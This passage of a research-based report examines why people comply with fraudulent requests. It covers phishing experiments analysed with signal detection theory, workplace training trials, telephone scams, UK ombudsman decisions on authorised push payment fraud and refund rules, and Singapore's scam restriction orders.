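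Later that month, Hanes asked the directors if he could borrow another $18 million, promising to use it to recover everything. Jim Tucker, a farmer on the board, had earlier believed the story that a large wire was meant to help a young borrower. Now he worried that the older directors might be swayed again. "I don't believe anything you've said," he told Hanes. The board unanimously rejected the request.

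### Knowledge, rules and colleagues

| Who received the request | What they knew | Whom they could ask | Rules | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hofling's nurses | The limit on the label of an unknown drug | Perhaps nobody, in the time they had | Several against the order | 21 of 22 complied |
| Rank and Jacobson's nurses | The effects of a familiar drug | Colleagues on the ward | The dose was too high | 16 of 18 refused |
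| Summers | Nothing about earlier hoaxes | Other staff, with the caller on the line | Training to cooperate with police | Complied |
| Simms | Nothing about earlier hoaxes | Other staff, who agreed with him | The same training | Saw through the call |
| Heartland's staff | The size of the wires, but a false reason for them | One another, all under Hanes | Daily limits and a duty to report | Complied |
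| Heartland's directors | How much had gone | One another, with authority over Hanes | The final say on borrowing | Refused |

Written rules were the factor that least distinguished the people who refused from those who complied. Hofling's nurses had the most rules to cite, and almost all of them complied. In principle, a rule makes refusing socially easier, because an employee can blame the rule instead of accusing anyone. But this fails if everybody knows the rule is a formality, or if the person asking for an exception also controls the employee's job.

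One senior regulator told the Heartland reviewers that any exception to the wire policy should have gone to the board. Staff could then have passed the form up for a decision by people who did not work for Hanes, rather than having to refuse him themselves. The Federal Reserve OIG report instead formally recommended telling banks more about cryptocurrency scams and training examiners to recognise them. That would help employees who had not noticed anything wrong, but would do little for any who were suspicious and afraid to speak.

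Specific knowledge seems to have mattered more than rules. Nurses who knew Valium could judge the dose, and the directors had a figure for the losses. Hanes distrusted cryptocurrency in general, but this did not help him recognise the particular fraud he faced. However, nobody in these cases tested the effect of knowledge alone, and the directors differed from the staff in power as much as in knowledge.

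Asking a colleague is the most common protection in these cases, appearing in Rank and Jacobson's wards, among Simms and his workmates, and in the stressed employee's conversation with Mitchell. As with much of the earlier material, this evidence is weakened because people who stop to ask may already be more doubtful. It also matters who the colleague is. The second employee on each Heartland wire answered to the same boss as the first and never stopped one. Mitchell, who was under no obligation to Hanes, recognized the fraud within a few minutes.

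Good advice is also of little use to someone who has already decided. The lottery victim in the Exeter study consulted his sons and an embassy, and paid anyway. Mitchell gave Hanes a correct answer hours before Hanes sent the $8 million. Mitchell could withhold his own $12 million, but he did not know about the bank's wires and had no authority to stop them.

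## Phishing tests that separate judging a message from acting on it

Nobody asked Heartland's staff what they believed as they sent each wire, but researchers can ask people what they believe in experiments on phishing, which is social engineering by a message or website that poses as a trusted source. They can show someone an email, ask whether it is genuine, and ask separately what the person would do with it. In the best-known experiment of this kind, participants fell for phishing emails mainly because they did not recognise them as phishing, rather than because they suspected fraud and clicked anyway. They also left a lot of emails alone, including many they thought were genuine.

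### What a click shows

Most workplace tests record only clicks, which are poor evidence that people believed the message. People also click from habit while clearing an inbox, because they are curious what a message is about, or while still in doubt. *Many Phish in the C* (2018) presents a formal model of this, in which each person has a baseline tendency to use each of several ways of deciding, including careful deliberation. The wording and look of an email can then trigger one way rather than another. A reader who clicks automatically may never have formed a view of the sender, and so may have had no suspicion to override.

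For *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility* (2017), Zinaida Benenson, Freya Gassmann and Robert Landwirth sent more than 1,200 university students a message from an invented person with a link to supposed party photographs, then asked those who clicked why they had done so. Of the students who got the message by email, 20% clicked, compared with 42.5% on Facebook. The most common reason they gave was curiosity (34%). Others said the message fitted something they were expecting (27%) or that they might know the sender (16%).

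People can click out of curiosity whether they believe a message or doubt it. A student wondering which party this was may have trusted the message, while one wondering what a stranger wanted may not have. Curiosity is also less embarrassing to report than having believed the message. Clicking on a link to photographs feels low-risk, much as answering a prize letter does, because the obvious danger comes only if the next page asks for a password.

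Not clicking is just as ambiguous. The person may have spotted the fraud, had no interest in the photographs, or never opened the message.

### Equal ability, different caution

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two kinds of message apart from how readily they raise the alarm. It assumes that every message gives the reader some impression of fishiness. Phishing messages seem fishier on average, but the two kinds overlap. The reader has a cut-off and treats anything above it as phishing. A hit is a phishing message above the cut-off, and a false alarm is an honest one above it. Two numbers then describe the reader:

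Sensitivity: d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Criterion: c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. Someone who cannot tell the messages apart at all has a d′ of zero. The value of c is negative for people who are quick to treat messages as phishing and positive for people who tend to trust them.

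Suppose Anna and Ben each go through 100 phishing emails and 100 honest ones.

| | Phishing emails refused | Honest emails refused | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 84 | 50 | 1 − 0 = 1 | −½(1 + 0) = −0.5 |
| Ben | 50 | 16 | 0 − (−1) = 1 | −½(0 − 1) = +0.5 |

The two are equally good at recognising phishing emails, but Anna is warier. An employer who counted only clicks would wrongly conclude that she was much better at recognising them.

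In a normal inbox, Anna's caution makes her ignore many honest messages. *Better Beware* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2019) puts the real share of phishing at less than 1% of emails. If 1% of 10,000 emails are phishing, Anna stops 84 attacks and ignores 4,950 honest messages, while Ben stops 50 attacks and ignores 1,584 honest messages. Anna does better than Ben overall only if falling for an attack is more than 99 times as bad as ignoring an honest message.

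There is a best cut-off for any given set of costs. It is the threshold rule again, with the share of phishing in the inbox as the starting level of suspicion:

c = (1/d′) × ln[(honest emails per phishing email) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, someone as perceptive as Anna or Ben should set c at ln(99/20), or about 1.6. This person would stop only 14% of attacks. Over 10,000 emails, the total harm would equal about 1,905 false alarms, compared with 2,000 for trusting every email. Suspicion therefore helps little at this level of ability, and Anna and Ben would both do better to trust every email than they do now. Suspicion would be more worthwhile if one successful attack could shut down an employer's network, but the employer would bear most of that loss, while the ignored emails are a nuisance to the employee.

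Real people seem to differ more in caution than in ability. In *The Geometry of Suspicion* (2026), participants' d′ values were fairly similar, but a related measure of their cut-off varied widely, with a long tail of people who were very reluctant to call an email phishing. Participants who scored higher on cybersecurity knowledge missed fewer phishing attempts, but their d′ was not significantly higher, so they may have missed fewer partly because they were warier.

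Many phishing tests measure only belief. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* (2024), participants rated 40 emails from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious", and rating a phishing email "possibly suspicious" counted as a hit. This is a sensible measure of detection, but someone who finds an email possibly suspicious may still open it, so the test would need a second question to predict what they would do.

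### Kelly Harmon's inbox

Casey Canfield, Baruch Fischhoff and Alex Davis asked both questions in an experiment published in 2016. They recruited 152 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs and paid them $5 each. The participants read a cartoon about how to spot phishing, then checked the email of Kelly Harmon, an imaginary employee of the Soma Corporation. Of the 40 emails, 19 were phishing, 19 were legitimate and two tested whether participants were paying attention.

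For every email, participants said whether it was phishing and chose what they would do with it, such as clicking the link, replying, archiving it, deleting it or reporting it as spam. They also rated how confident they were and how bad it would be to fall for the email if it was phishing. The researchers randomised whether participants judged the email or chose an action first.

In the table, "refused" means that participants called an email phishing in the detection task, or chose anything except clicking in the behaviour task. The detection percentages come from the researchers' later reanalysis. The behaviour percentages are estimates calculated from the average d′ and c.

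| Task | d′ | c | Phishing emails refused | Honest emails refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection: is this phishing? | 0.96 | 0.32 | 56% | 23% |
| Behaviour: what would you do? | 0.39 | −0.54 | About 77% | About 63% |

Participants leaned towards calling emails genuine when judging them but towards not clicking when choosing what to do, so the criterion changed sign between the tasks. They failed to recognise 44% of the phishing emails but clicked on only about 23%. If they had clicked on every email they thought genuine and no others, they would have fallen for nearly twice as many attacks.

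This counts against treating phishing mainly as a failure to act on suspicion. Some participants may still have clicked on emails they had called fraudulent, and the averages do not show how often. But the 44% would have remained even if all of them had always acted on their suspicions. In *Gone phishin'* (2016), Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the results, Canfield explained that people were generally cautious but detected phishing too poorly to keep computer systems safe.

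Participants also had little idea when they were wrong. In the 2019 reanalysis, which added a second sample of 98 people, average confidence on phishing emails was 86%, but accuracy was 58%. When participants were 90 to 99% confident about a phishing email, they were right only 56% of the time. The hardest phishing email fooled 85% of participants and the easiest fooled 15%, yet average confidence hardly changed between emails.

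The low d′ for behaviour could mean that people judge emails less well when they have to act, but it could also come from the scoring, which treats archiving an honest newsletter unread as a sign of suspicion. For at least 40% of the honest emails, participants correctly called the email honest but did not click. Some of that was probably caution and some was probably lack of interest in Kelly Harmon's emails.

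The experiment also made people more suspicious than they would be at work. Half the emails were phishing, and participants had just read about the danger. One attention check was a message asking them to mark it as not phishing, but so many found this suspicious and marked it as phishing that the researchers had to drop the check. At work, participants would presumably trust more messages and so detect fewer attacks.

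More importantly for suspicious compliance, participants lost nothing by ignoring a request from Kelly Harmon's boss, and nobody was waiting for a reply. They were also only imagining what they would do, and Sommers and Bohns found that people who imagined an experimenter asking to search their phones were badly wrong about how they would respond. The phishing experiment shows that poor detection is enough to explain a lot of phishing, but it removed most of the pressures that could make a suspicious employee comply.

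In the 2019 reanalysis, participants who expected worse consequences were better at judging their own accuracy on phishing emails but worse at it on honest ones. Canfield and colleagues attributed this to a general tendency to call emails phishing. Frightening people is therefore likely to shift their bias (c) without changing their sensitivity (d′), so it matters which problem an employer has. Shifting bias may be worthwhile, since Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, compared the benefits and costs of different measures and found a greater net benefit in reducing people's bias towards trusting emails than in improving their sensitivity. The drawback is ignored messages, such as Anna's 4,950, which affects every honest sender.

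### Test scores and infected computers

A test of imaginary emails is more useful if people who score well on it are also safer in real life. In *Replication*, Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017) gave the task to 98 members of the Security Behavior Observatory, mostly students and retirees, who had volunteered to have monitoring software on their home computers. They detected phishing about as well as the online workers, and their scores were related to their answers on a questionnaire about security habits. But the scores did not predict whether their computers had malicious software or files on them, or had connected to malicious web addresses.

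The 2019 reanalysis found one weak correlation in the same data (−0.27). People whose confidence more accurately reflected whether they were right were somewhat less likely to have malicious files on their computers. This is weak evidence, because only nine of the 93 computers with usable records had no malicious files, and the researchers tested several measures before finding a link.

These results do not show that detecting phishing is useless, because a malicious file can also come from a pirated game or an infected advertisement, without any email. The number of programs people had installed was a better predictor than most of their test scores. But the replication means that a d′ measured on Kelly Harmon's inbox is weak evidence of how safe a particular person is at home.

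### Warnings that people explain away

In *Do Security Toolbars Actually Prevent Phishing Attacks?* (2006), Min Wu, Robert Miller and Simson Garfinkel tested whether an on-screen security warning raises suspicion at the right moment. Thirty people played the personal assistant of a man called John Smith and handled 20 emails asking them to do tasks for him on shopping and banking sites. Five of the emails led to fake sites. A browser toolbar showed information about each site. The researchers tried three toolbar designs, each with ten people.

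The fake sites succeeded in 45%, 38% and 33% of attempts, depending on the toolbar. The lowest rate was for the toolbar that told people directly that a site might be fraudulent. Twenty of the 30 people fell for at least one attack. Some of those 20 had not looked at the toolbar, but 12 had noticed something wrong and found an innocent reason for it. One person decided that a strange address must belong to a company working for the travel site Travelocity. Another saw that a supposed Yahoo page was registered in Brazil and thought Yahoo might have opened a branch there.

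Like the woman on the fake vehicle-registration site, they may no longer have been suspicious when they typed in the password. Their explanations were reasonable, since honest companies do use odd addresses and outside contractors, and people have learned that such signs are often harmless. The assistant also had a job to finish for John Smith, which gave the participants a reason to prefer the innocent explanation.

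Warnings work better when they interrupt people. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong had 60 people buy things online, then sent them fake emails about their purchases. 97% fell for at least one email. When the browser blocked the fake page and made people choose whether to continue, 79% heeded the warning. Only one participant heeded a passive warning that didn't block the page. As well as informing people, the blocking warning made leaving the easy option, because they had to do something to get past it.

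In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied what people do outside the laboratory, using records of more than 25 million warnings in the browsers Firefox and Chrome. People clicked through roughly a tenth of Firefox's warnings about phishing and malicious software, and up to a quarter of Chrome's. For encryption warnings, the figures were about 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Encryption warnings often appear because an honest site has been badly set up, so people may have been right to ignore many of them. As with Hofling's nurses and telephoned orders, people have little reason to stop at a danger sign that is usually a false alarm. The records don't show what people believed, so they cannot separate those who thought a warning was mistaken from those who thought it was probably right and took the risk.

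### An unpaid invoice at NIST

The strongest workplace evidence about why people click comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where one unit of about 70 people took part in a long series of phishing exercises. They knew that test emails would come but not when. Click rates in the first 12 exercises ranged from 1.6% to 49.3%, and nobody could explain the variation. Greene, Steves and colleagues therefore added an anonymous survey to the next three exercises, in 2016 (*User Context*, 2018).

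| Test email | Clicked | Clickers who answered | Non-clickers who answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new voicemail | 8 of 69 (11.6%) | 8 of 8 | 13 of 61 |
| An unpaid invoice | 15 of 73 (20.5%) | 10 of 15 | 15 of 58 |
| An order confirmation | 6 of 66 (9.1%) | 4 of 6 | 30 of 60 |

None of these emails asked for a password. The invoice email appeared to come from a made-up colleague, Jill Preston, and asked the reader to pay according to the terms in an attachment. The people who fell for it mostly dealt with contracts or payments. One had helped with credit card orders, and another had spoken to someone new in accounts the day before. A real unpaid invoice had also recently caused trouble in the unit. People who never handled money immediately found the email odd.

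Non-clickers worried about what might happen if they clicked, such as downloading malicious software, while clickers often worried about what might happen if they didn't. Clickers mentioned a missed contract payment, a genuine complaint going unanswered, or a voicemail from a supervisor who needed something done. Under the threshold rule, the email had raised B for them, even though the sender made no threat.

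That could produce suspicious compliance, but only a few of the clickers' remarks suggest it. One said the invoice "seemed a little out of the ordinary but legit email address". Another "thought it was odd" to get the voicemail message but did not connect it with phishing. Both noticed something unusual, but neither said they thought the message was probably fraudulent. The official-looking address seems to have reassured the first. Most of the others found the story believable.

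Clickers and non-clickers differed most clearly in whether they described checking the email. Several non-clickers looked for Jill Preston in the staff directory and could not find her. One worked out that the sales tax on the fake order was higher than Maryland's 6%. Another first took the "Fed" in Preston's address as proof that the email was genuine, but felt that something was a little off. This person reread the email several times, noticed that the attachment was the wrong type, searched the directory and reported the email. Mild doubt was enough here because checking took a minute and didn't require accusing anyone. No clicker described checking the email, though three people phoned the researchers after the invoice exercise to make sure the survey was not another trick.

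These numbers are small, and the two groups received their surveys at different times. Clickers received theirs just after learning they had been caught, when they had a motive to make the email sound convincing. Non-clickers received theirs a week later, and only 58 of 179 replied. People who had spotted the fraud were probably more likely to reply than people who had deleted the email unread, so the survey may make non-clickers as a group look more careful than they were.

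### Three thousand telephone calls

Because a caller expects an answer, people have less chance to stop and check than they do with email. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Huahong Tu, Adam Doupé and colleagues made scam calls to 3,000 people at a university over one working week, without warning them. In each of the ten versions of the call, a recorded voice asked for the last four digits of the person's Social Security number. The versions differed in the caller's supposed employer, the voice, the area code, the caller ID name and whether the caller offered a reward or made a threat.

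Faking the caller ID so that the call appeared to come from a real organisation significantly affected how many people gave their digits. A faked caller ID is the telephone equivalent of Jill Preston's government address. The researchers also asked people who had entered digits whether the call had convinced them. Someone who suspects a scam can type in four random digits to see what happens next, so counting every entry as a success would have overstated how many people the scam had fooled.

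The caller was a recording, however, so people could hang up without worrying about giving offence. The study therefore tested trust more than the discomfort of refusing someone. A live caller who sounds hurt or impatient could get more compliance from people who doubt him, but this experiment did not measure how much more.

### Training at work

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether this works, because the employees who get the lesson are the ones who just clicked, and many of them would click more than their colleagues next time even if the lesson helped. Comparing them with those colleagues can make useful training look harmful. The better trials avoid this by choosing at random who gets the lesson.

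Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun ran a 15-month phishing test with more than 14,000 employees of a large company, described in *Phishing in Organizations* (2022). Almost a third of the employees fell for at least one test email. Those offered a voluntary lesson after clicking became, if anything, more likely to fall for later ones. The researchers thought the lesson might have given people a false sense of security, perhaps because they took it as a sign that the company was looking after them. Warnings on suspicious emails helped. So did a button for reporting them, because enough employees used it quickly to reveal new attacks. The button is also easy for a doubtful person to use, since they don't have to decide whether the email is genuine or reply to the sender.

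Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues found slightly better but still very weak results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). They sent ten test emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital group. Employees who received training failed about 1.7 percentage points less often than those who did not. Recently completing the compulsory annual course made no significant difference. The email's topic mattered far more. Under 2% clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, while over 30% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy.

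A reduction of 1.7 percentage points does little to protect an organisation that a single click can harm. If each of 50 recipients has a 10% chance of clicking, independently of the others, the chance of at least one click is 99.5%. If training cuts each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance of at least one click is still 98.7%.

In the hospital trial, three-quarters of those who saw the training page spent a minute or less on it. Most had little chance to learn anything, so the trial doesn't show that people learn the lesson and then ignore it. People who completed an interactive version were less likely to fail later, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain and other colleagues examined the parts of this kind of training and concluded that any benefit came from the test email reminding people of the danger.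 The content of the lesson, which few employees read, added little. They saw phishing as a problem of attention more than of knowledge.

That fits an article from McMaster University's DeGroote School of Business on research into busy computer users. Short prompts worked by reminding users to look out for phishing, and they worked best when they arrived while the workload was heavy. A person who needs such a prompt either had not thought of phishing or had forgotten about it while doing something else, so they were not suppressing a suspicion.

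Falling click rates don't show that people have become better at recognising phishing either, because Ben could halve his clicks just by becoming as wary as Anna. To tell the difference, an employer would have to send honest messages that were equally unexpected and count how many employees ignored those too. The employer could also ask a few clickers straight away how sure they had been that the email was genuine, which would show how many had doubts. The large trials recorded what employees clicked on, but none included this question at the time.

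## Payments customers make after their bank warns them

In authorised payment fraud, customers often make a payment after a bank employee, a police officer or a relative has told them outright that it looks like a scam. In phishing tests, by contrast, people mostly have to notice the danger themselves. A warning does not prove that the customer suspected fraud. In the best-documented cases, the fraudster had already given the customer a reason to discount the bank's warning.

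### A warning the fraudster has predicted

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the customer passes the bank's security checks and sends the money, so the criminal doesn't have to get past them. The money usually goes to an account from which the criminals quickly move it on. British customers lost £460 million this way in 2023, according to *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Frontier Economics wrote for the Payment Systems Regulator. Most British bank transfers arrive almost at once, and banks recover only about 16% of the money in claims that qualify for a refund.

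A bank must normally carry out its customer's instructions, so the last defence is often an on-screen warning or a phone call just before the payment. Fraudsters know what these checks involve. Ruth, a victim in the Which? interviews, asked a man who claimed to be from her bank's fraud department how she could know he was genuine. He listed her recent purchases, then talked her through the payment, describing each screen before it appeared, including the fraud warning, which he said they needed to override. She sent £9,000. Another caller told Aliyah, aged 19, that she would see a warning with her first payment and that he would remove it for the next. Her bank did not repeat the warning when she paid the same person again, so he seemed to control her account.

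A telephoned order told Hofling's nurses little because real doctors gave so many, and a fraudster can weaken a bank's warning in the same way. Suppose a customer is 20% suspicious and thinks that banks question 90% of fraudulent payments but only 10% of honest ones. A warning then raises the customer's suspicion to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%.

If the fraudster has convinced the customer that banks question every payment of this size, both percentages become 100% and the customer's suspicion stays at 20%. If the fraudster has said that the bank's own staff are the thieves, the customer may even take the bank's attempt to stop the payment as proof that the fraudster is right.

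### Four calls about a builder

The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between British customers and financial firms. Its decision *DRN-5892698* concerns a Co-operative Bank customer over 80, anonymised as "Mr A". In July 2024, a caller claimed to be investigating fraud inside the bank. The caller asked Mr A to send money to trap the culprit, promised that he would get it back and told him to keep the operation secret.

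The bank put both of his payments on hold and spoke to him four times. The ombudsman listened to the recordings, in which the conversations went roughly like this:

1. The adviser asked what the payment was for. Mr A said he was paying his builder, and explained how he had found him, what work he had done and why there were two payments.
2. The adviser told him to answer honestly and said the bank might be unable to recover money sent to a scammer.
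3. The adviser asked whether he had been "told to lie to us today or coached on what to say", perhaps by someone claiming to be the police or the bank. Mr A said no.
4. The adviser said that any such coaching was fraud and that he should call the police. Mr A said he understood.

The bank then released the money, £9,633 on the first day and £2,380 on the next. The scammer had been listening on another line. One call cut off when an adviser asked about an invoice. The ombudsman thought the scammer had probably ended it to prepare an answer, which Mr A gave when he rang back.

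The adviser's question described Mr A's situation almost exactly, but it failed because the scammer's story gave him a reason to lie. In that story, bank staff were under investigation, so telling one of them the truth could have ruined the investigation. His lies show that he expected the bank to object, but not that he doubted the story himself.

Delay did not help either. The bank imposed a 24-hour wait on at least one payment, and Mr A asked it to hurry because he wanted to pay his bills. He still made the second payment nearly a day after the first. He later argued that the bank should have given him time to think or sent him to a branch. The ombudsman disagreed because Mr A had already had time and the scammer had told him not to discuss the matter with anyone. In the lottery experiments, people changed their minds once the adviser had left, but Mr A was still taking instructions from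 the scammer.

### An hour with the police

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5922437* includes messages the victim exchanged with a scammer during the fraud, so it does not depend on his memory alone. "Mr S", a Halifax customer, answered an advertisement for trading courses in December 2023. By July 2024 he had sent about £174,000 to what he thought was an investment platform. Much of it went through accounts in his own name at two payment firms, which the ombudsman calls R and W.

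| Date in 2024 | Warning or obstacle | Mr S's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 January | Halifax asked about a £20,000 payment | Said he was just moving his money |
| 10 January | Halifax stressed that he must tell the truth about a £25,000 payment | Said nobody had told him to lie, and praised the checks |
| 30 January | R closed his account | Opened one with W |
| 31 January | Halifax stopped a £20 payment and told him it suspected social engineering | Said he was buying materials for a house extension |
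| 31 January | Halifax called the police, who spoke to him in a branch for over an hour | Did not tell them that anyone was helping him, then asked Halifax to unblock his account |
| 4 February | W closed his account, saying he was probably being scammed | Later paid by credit card |

In March, a card payment to another company failed. The scammer told Mr S to give "drug addiction" as the reason for the purchase. "Fine, but what's the company?" Mr S replied. He also asked what to say if Halifax put him through to its fraud department, writing, "They will be suspicious."

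He could evidently see how the payment would look to a fraud investigator, but he treated this as a practical problem. He expresses no doubt about the investment itself in the messages the ombudsman quotes. He may still have had doubts, since someone who has already sent a large sum has little reason to tell the person holding it that he suspects fraud. Like Hanes in Kansas, he also stood to gain a great deal if the story was true.

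Mr S blamed the bank for his loss of trust. Its staff had called the police, who questioned him in front of other customers and took his passport and driving licence, which he found humiliating. The ombudsman accepted that Halifax could have handled the day more sensitively, and thought it reasonable for the bank to pay him £225 on top of the £60 it had offered. But the ombudsman did not think Halifax should refund the payments, because Mr S had misled it both before and after that visit, and the scammers had told him not to trust it. Still, the incident could have made matters worse, because a customer who has been told that the bank is against him is unlikely to change his mind after the police question him in public.

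### Specific questions and time to think

These cases cannot show how often warnings work, because customers who take a warning seriously lose nothing and have no reason to complain to an ombudsman. The Which? researchers also interviewed only people who had lost money, so any warning those people received had failed.

Fintech News Singapore reports that Singapore police texted more than 14,200 potential victims whom banks had identified in the first half of 2025, and that this helped avert S$145 million in losses. That is about S$10,200 per person, but the figure depends on an estimate of what they would otherwise have sent. The article mentions no comparison group of people who weren't texted.

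One British firm told Frontier Economics that its fraud losses were about 50% lower than it had forecast after it introduced fraud-detection models, holds on risky payments, clearer warnings and customer education. It introduced these in one programme, so the result cannot show which of them worked, and the 50% figure depends on the accuracy of the firm's own forecast.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5598937* illustrates the weakness of general warnings. In November 2024, a caller told a company director, "Mr C", that someone was misusing his card and that he had to move the company's money. He did not recognise the number, so he asked the caller to ring back from one belonging to his bank, Zempler. The caller did so by faking the caller ID. Mr C checked the number online, found that it matched and sent £23,500. To do so, he had to get past four screens:

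- a statement that Zempler never phones customers to ask them to move money to a safe account;
- a question about whether someone on the phone was asking him to pay, to which he probably answered no;
- a warning about false bills, because he had given "paying for a bill" as the reason;
- a notice that the name he had entered did not match the name on the receiving account.

Zempler showed the first two warnings with most or all payments of this kind, so seeing them was no sign that this payment was riskier than others. The first could still have protected him, because it described the exact trick. But the caller knew the screens, mentioned each one before it appeared and reassured him. The ombudsman pointed out that a caller, unlike a fixed warning, can answer a customer's doubts as they arise.

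Mr C became suspicious when he received codes for card payments to businesses he had never dealt with, which did not fit the caller's story. He asked his wife, who thought it might be a scam, and he ended the call. Evidence the caller had not prepared him for and an opinion from outside the conversation persuaded him to stop, after four screens had failed to do so.

Specific questions should, in principle, work better than general messages, because the bank can match its warning to the customer's answers. But Mr C gave false answers and received the wrong warning, while Mr A received the right one and denied that it applied. Delays, similarly, help only if the customer uses the time to speak to someone else. The browser warnings that blocked a page worked far better than passive ones, but the people who saw them had nobody on the phone telling them to carry on.

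Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, tried to use the method that worked on Ruth against scammers. Their AI tool predicts what a scammer will write next and shows the prediction to the user. If the next message matches, the user has evidence of a scam, which a general warning could not provide. Participants became better at recognising scams, especially job scams, but those most at risk were often the least receptive to the tool.

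Some people may resist a warning because believing it would be painful. Katie, who lost £4,000 in a romance scam, told Which? that discovering the truth "felt like a bereavement". A bank employee who warns someone in her position is asking her to give up a relationship as well as cancel a payment. Like some of the Exeter victims, she might pay partly so that she can keep hoping. But a victim's grief afterwards is not evidence of how much they suspected during the fraud, and Susan, who had pushed her first question aside, told Which? she was sure the request came from her daughter by the time a cashier asked if it was genuine.

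### Refunds and ignored warnings in Britain

Since 30 October 2024, British law has given banks more time to investigate suspicious payments. A bank with reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived a customer can now hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days. The bank must still use that time well, because a coached customer can keep repeating a false explanation, such as that the money is for a builder, throughout the delay.

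A separate rule makes banks refund most victims of authorised payment fraud. It covers payments made since 7 October 2024 through Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, and a similar rule covers the system for large same-day payments. The Financial Ombudsman Service sets out the main conditions in Mr C's case:

- The money must have gone to a British account that the victim did not control.
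- The victim must report the fraud within 13 months of the last payment.
- The bank must refund up to £85,000 and may deduct an excess of up to £100.
- The bank can refuse if the customer ignored its warning through gross negligence, unless the customer was vulnerable.

The victim's bank and the bank that received the money share the cost equally. The rule would still not cover much of Mr S's loss, because he paid by card or into accounts in his own name.

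Gross negligence means a "significant degree of carelessness", and the bank has to prove it. Paying after a warning does not prove it on its own. The warning must be specific to the customer and the payment, and make clear how likely the bank thinks the payment is to be fraudulent. Whoever decides the claim must also consider how complex the scam was and whether the victim was under the scammer's influence.

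Zempler argued that Mr C had been suspicious, because he had questioned the first number, and should have rung the bank himself. The ombudsman thought he had taken a sensible precaution and then reasonably believed the caller, and ordered Zempler to refund the £23,500, less any excess. A stricter rule could have led to the opposite decision, which would have left Mr C worse off for asking a question than if he had asked none. Arguments like Zempler's also give victims who want a refund a reason to hide their doubts.

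Mr A, by contrast, got no refund. The voluntary code that applied in July 2024 allowed a bank to refuse one if the customer had no reasonable basis for believing the payment was legitimate. His case might be less clear-cut today. The advisers asked specific questions but never told him that his payment was probably fraudulent, because they believed him about the builder.

In practice, banks seldom refuse refunds because the customer lacked caution. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that they rejected 3% of claims on this ground in the 18 months to 31 March 2026, and returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible cases. Frontier Economics puts the share returned at 65%, up from 54% before the change, but this includes losses that the rule does not cover. Frontier also found that one firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims for lack of caution, while others rejected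 none.

Losses fell too. Frontier Economics estimates that the monthly value of these frauds was 21% lower in the first year of the new rule than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. As evidence that the rule caused the fall, Frontier instead points out that losses fell most at firms that had previously had the highest fraud rates, and so had most to gain from prevention. Some of the fall at those firms would probably have happened anyway, since unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average. Some fraud may also have moved to payments abroad, which the rule does not cover. Losses on those payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

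Critics had feared that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. Neither the regulator nor the evaluators found evidence of this, but their data are limited. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the policy, so it could not have made most of them careless. The low rejection rate may also reflect how hard it is to prove gross negligence, which several firms complained about. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026.

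### Restriction orders in Singapore

Under Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025, which took effect on 1 July 2025, the police can order banks to restrict a customer's accounts. Sun Xueling, then a home affairs minister, said the government introduced the law because some victims refused to believe they were being defrauded despite repeated warnings. She gave this reason in *A guide to the new Protection from Scams Bill*, published by the governing party's magazine, Petir.

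According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, an officer issuing an order must reasonably believe that the person will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw cash for one or borrow for a scammer's benefit, and that the order is necessary to protect the person. Fintech News Singapore describes the orders as a last resort after approaches such as involving relatives, social workers or counsellors. Officers consider whether the person is still in contact with the scammers, has already sent them money and continues to believe them.

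A restriction order blocks transfers and the use of cash machines and credit. It lasts up to 30 days, according to Must Share News' *Police can now restrict bank accounts of likely scam victims* (2025), and the police can extend it five times, for a total of about six months. The account holder can ask the police to release money for daily expenses, medical bills or insurance. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025 in force* explains that the account holder can also appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order stays in place during the appeal.

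The police have rarely used this power. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) lists 12 orders by 15 February 2026, of which nine were still in force. The police had lifted one because they no longer thought the person was at risk, and two had reached the limit of five extensions. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and the police had approved it. The government decided not to prioritise milder restrictions, such as limits on transfers, because banks had said these would require major changes to their systems.

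Six months without access to their savings may not have changed the minds of the two people whose orders reached the limit, though the police may instead have renewed the orders out of caution. The ministry did not say whether either person later sent more money. Twelve people are also too few to explain national trends. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) puts scam losses for the first half of 2026 at S$410.6 million, down 17.9% from a year earlier. Victims made the transfers themselves in 80.8% of the 16,821 scams, or about 13,600 cases.

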